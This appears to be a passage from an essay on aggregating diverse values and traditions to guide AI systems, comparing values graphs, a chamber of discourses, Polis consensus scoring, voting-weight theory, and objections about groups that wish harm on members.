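1. A participant picks a difficult request that someone might make to a chatbot, for example from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
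2. A chatbot asks the participant what a good answer would pay attention to. If the participant replies with a slogan, it asks about choices the participant has made in their own life.
3. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to.
4. A language model writes a story about someone who moves from one value to another. Other participants say whether that person became wiser.
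5. If most of them say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second.
6. PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, scores each value by the arrows that lead to it, including indirect ones.

The result was a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants typically spent 15 minutes on the process, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. That is encouraging, but they judged its place beside two neighbouring values, not the whole graph.

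In 60 of the conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top as more arrows came in, but fell slightly when the researchers ranked values by direct votes. So a procedure that takes input only from individuals can give a few people's experience more influence than their numbers would. However, this evidence covers one value on one question, and only about 13 of the 60 conversations produced that value.

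An arrow in the graph is a little like progress within a tradition, where a later view explains what was right and wrong in an earlier one. But the participants judged a short story that a language model had written to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, whereas people in a tradition may have lived by a value for centuries and found out what goes wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result.

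The cards may also change what religious people mean. In one of the paper's examples, a card replaces the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" with questions such as whether a girl could talk to someone with more wisdom and life experience. Many believers obey a religious leader because they think God gave that leader authority, and the card leaves this out. The method would probably work better if people who know a tradition well wrote some of the cards and ordinary participants decided which values are wiser. The method would also need testing outside the United States, as Klingefjord and colleagues say.

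### A chamber without constituencies

Dryzek and Niemeyer's Chamber of Discourses would give seats to discourses instead of persons. Researchers would select its members by Q methodology or other means, because elected members would represent the people who voted for them. Each discourse should have several speakers, so that none loses out just because its only speaker is inarticulate. With 15 to 20 members, the chamber could have three or four speakers for each of five discourses.

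The chamber could consist of people committed to a single discourse or people who find some truth in several. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest having a chamber for each, a "Chamber of Extremism" and a "Chamber of Moderation". Committed members would be better at bringing out the range of positions, and moderates would be better at reaching a judgement across them. The moderates could also act as a kind of jury, listening to the committed speakers. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this speculative, but it fits MacIntyre's account of how traditions learn from each other. Aquinas, for example, would have suited the Chamber of Moderation because he knew both Augustine and Aristotle from the inside.

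Taken literally, the proposal could give a country's parliament a new upper house, in which several hundred citizens would serve a term and smaller panels would deliberate on particular issues. The World Bank or the World Trade Organization could also set up such a chamber to justify its work to people beyond its member states. Dryzek and Niemeyer also imagine "sustainability tribunes" who would speak for sustainable development inside national governments, though they expect the governments that most need tribunes to welcome them least.

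The chamber would be useful as an adviser but would have a serious gap as the only decision-maker. If members representing five discourses agree that a forest should close, their agreement doesn't show whether forty people will lose their jobs or forty thousand. The members could look up the number, but none of them would have to answer to the people who lost their jobs.

### Three proposals and three groups

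Mixed procedures are meant to close this gap by counting both persons and groups. In a widely used method on the website Polis, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and software sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. For each statement, the software estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees, then multiplies these chances. The product, called *group-informed consensus*, is high only when every group tends to agree. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used it to choose principles for a language model from public suggestions, partly to guard against the tyranny of the majority.

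Polis groups people by how they vote, not by tradition. But The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that an opinion group need not come from an algorithm, so organisers could instead group people by tradition and apply the same formula. Suppose 100 people belong to three traditions, with 60, 30 and 10 adherents, and vote on three unrelated proposals.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
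| Support among the 60 | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| Support among the 30 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Support among the 10 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Total supporters | 58 | 57 | 36 |
| Product of the three shares | 0.009 | 0.198 | 0.072 |
| Lowest share in any group | 10% | 55% | 20% |
| Average of the three shares | 37% | 58% | 47% |
| One bloc vote per group | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Square-root bloc votes | 47% | 100% | 53% |

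X narrowly beats Y by headcount, although hardly anyone outside the largest tradition wants X. Y is far ahead by the product, and also by the lowest share in any group, which *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses to measure consensus. Most people would probably agree that Y is the better choice, since it has only one fewer supporter than X and is acceptable to a majority in every group.

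Z is more worrying. If each tradition casts one vote for whatever most of its adherents want, Z passes by two votes to one, although 64 of the 100 people don't support it. Weighting each tradition's vote by the square root of its size doesn't change the result. The weights are about 7.7, 5.5 and 3.2, so the two smaller traditions together still outvote the largest.

Equal weighting is only part of the cause, because a bloc vote also counts 60% support as 100% and 20% as zero. If organisers instead average the three groups' levels of support, still weighting the groups equally, Z gets 47% and fails. So an assembly that wants traditions to count equally would do better to record the level of support within each than to give each a single vote.

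Another way to stop Z is to use two chambers, one for persons and one for groups, and require a majority in both. Only Y would then pass, because X would fail in the chamber of groups and Z would fail in the chamber of persons. Switzerland has a similar rule for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and of cantons. But far fewer proposals would pass under such a rule. In the example, the 16 people in the middle tradition and the six in the smallest could block a proposal that the other 78 people want.

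The product doesn't create vetoes in this way, but it can still favour a minority's proposal. Without Y, the product would rank Z above X, even though X has 22 more supporters. The product is therefore safer for finding common ground than for making decisions. An assembly may not need a single winner. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points to methods that select several statements, so that a minority can have a statement of its own even if nobody else agrees with it.

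Klingefjord and colleagues object that statements with support in every group are often vague or empty. They quote a principle that tells an AI to choose the response with "the most good qualities". This is a risk, since people who disagree about forests can easily agree to "respect nature". But *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant association between ambiguity and cross-group support in any of the four sets of Polis data it examined. This doesn't rule out a link, but it suggests that vagueness isn't the main reason statements win support across groups.

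### Splitting the smallest group

The product, like bloc votes, depends on how many groups there are. Suppose the organisers decide that the tradition with ten adherents is really two traditions of five, with three people in each half supporting Y, and nobody changes their mind. Y's product falls from 0.198 to 0.119, because there is one more fraction to multiply by. X's product falls to zero, because its only supporter in the old group can't be in both halves.

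An uneven split can change the winner. Suppose one new tradition consists of the six people who support Y and the other of the four who don't. Y then has no support in the second tradition, so its product is zero. If four of Z's six supporters are in the first tradition and two are in the second, Z's product is 0.04, and Z beats Y although 21 fewer people support it.

Polis softens this effect by adding one to the number who agree and two to the number of votes. This adjustment is meant for groups with few votes, and it ensures that no group's estimate is exactly zero. Y then stays ahead of Z, but only by 0.047 to 0.039. The danger is plausible because clustering software separates people who vote differently, and may draw its lines exactly where they disagree. The Computational Democracy Project accepts that there is no one right way to find opinion groups.

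*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a problem that arose in work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. If statements must do well in every group by age, gender, religiosity and so on, one subgroup can rule out a statement that bridges the main divide. A wrong prediction about that subgroup would be enough to exclude the statement. The team therefore added statements that did well on a second measure, borrowed from the system Twitter used to choose notes that add context to posts.

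Organisers could also make a group's influence on the product depend on its size, by raising each share to the power of the group's fraction of the population. For Y this gives 0.55^0.6 × 0.60^0.3 × 0.60^0.1, or about 0.57, compared with 0.37 for X and 0.31 for Z. Y still wins, and X now ranks above Z. With this weighting, splitting a group into halves with the same opinions doesn't change the scores. But splitting a group along a disagreement between its members would still lower the score, so organisers would still need a fair way to decide who belongs together.

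### Why correlation pulls the weights in opposite directions

Square-root weights go back to the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 considered how to share votes among countries in a world body. If people vote independently and are evenly divided, the chance that one person's vote decides the result within a country falls roughly in proportion to the square root of its population. Giving each country a weight proportional to the square root of its population offsets this, so people in large and small countries have about the same influence.

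In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) instead look for the weights that would do the most good for everyone in total. The best weight for a representative is the expected difference between the number of people in their group who agree with their vote and the number who disagree, because that is how much the group as a whole stands to gain. For example, if 62% of a group favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, the group's net gain from passing it is 24% of its population.

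Weighting countries' votes by population can produce more decisions that a majority of people oppose than giving each country an equal vote. In one example, two countries have one person each and a third has three people, all with independent preferences. Under proportional weights, the third country always decides, so two of its people can defeat the other three. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which amount to one vote per country because any two countries can outvote the third.

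The best weights depend heavily on how much people within a group want the same things. If their preferences are independent, the margin between majority and minority will typically be about 80 people in a group of 10,000 and about 800 in a group of a million. So the second group should have only 10 times the weight, even though it is 100 times larger. If everyone in each group wants the same thing, the margins are 10,000 and a million, and the weights should be proportional to population.

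Correlation has the opposite effect on judgements. If the correlation is 0.1, the earlier formula gives an effective number of judgements of about 10 for both 10,000 people and a million.

| Weight of a group of 1,000,000 compared with one of 10,000 | Members independent | Members strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| To pool judgements | 100 to 1 | About 1 to 1 |
| To serve interests | 10 to 1 | About 100 to 1 |

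Both effects follow from the same expression, 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. For judgements, dividing *n* by it gives the effective number of judgements. For interests, multiplying *n* by it and taking the square root gives a rough measure of how large a group's margin is likely to be. With a correlation of 0.1, the groups of 60, 30 and 10 get about 40%, 36% and 24% of the total weight for judgements, and about 57%, 30% and 12% for interests. The weights for interests are close to the groups' shares of the population.

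So the right weights depend on what the assembly is doing. Whether living people owe anything to their ancestors is a question for judgement, and large traditions should count for only a little more than small ones. Who will lose income if a forest closes is a question about interests, and the number of people matters much more. Most real decisions involve both kinds of question, so an assembly could handle them at different stages, giving traditions about equal time while the members work out what they think and then counting persons when they decide. This would fit well with Afnan's argument in *Globalisation, Legitimacy and Public Deliberation* that global rules can gain legitimacy through dialogue between value systems, rather than through one system's victory or neutrality between them all.

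The argument about interests depends on assumptions that often don't hold for traditions. Barberà and Jackson consider a choice between only two options and assume that preferences in one country are independent of those in another. Without that independence, the best rule is no longer a simple set of weights. The preferences of different traditions are unlikely to be independent, because some people belong to two traditions and a drought or a fall in timber prices affects them all. The simple versions of the model also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake and that representatives vote as most of their people want. If a representative ignores what the group's members want, the group should get less weight. This is a further reason for caution about speakers whose adherents never chose them.

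The voting weights that do the most good in total can still be unfair. If three groups contain one, one and seven blocs of like-minded people, those weights let the largest group decide everything. People in the other two groups could then lose every vote for years.

### When a group wants to hurt someone

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what advanced AI should aim at, objects to all attempts to make an AI do what a group wants. He argues that a group is a different kind of thing from an individual, so there is no general reason to expect that doing what it wants will be good for each person in it. This is obvious when the group wants something bad to happen to one of its members.

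Cederborg's best-known example is directed at coherent extrapolated volition. One way to combine people's wishes is to have imagined delegates bargain over what the AI will do. If they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone, and the other 99% would be better off accepting. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a lottery as the fallback.

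A different starting point would prevent this form of blackmail, but it wouldn't solve the more common problem of people having wishes about how others should live. Most adherents of Nadia's tradition support the rule about daughters' land, and their wish counts against her even when only individuals vote. Cederborg proposes giving each person a meaningful say over whether the AI adopts preferences about her. This resembles an individual veto on basic rights and needs similar limits, because otherwise a landowner could veto a tax on the grounds that it was about him.

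Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would instead exempt some standards from any vote. They argue that AI should not follow people's combined preferences, because large majorities in some places accept caste segregation or hitting children. They don't think extrapolation solves the problem, since it still relies on what people would want. They want AI to be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to different cultures only where these limits allow it. But it isn't clear that this would help Nadia. By lawfulness they mainly mean that authorities apply rules predictably and impersonally, and a court could apply the rule about daughters to every family in the same way.

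*Positive Alignment* proposes letting individual users and communities set the goals of the AI systems they use, with many centres of oversight rather than a single procedure for the whole world. This makes a terrible worldwide mistake less likely and lets people in small traditions use their own standards without having to win a global vote. But if Nadia's community sets up a system to advise families on inheritance and she wants different advice, someone still has to decide whether the system should follow her or the community.
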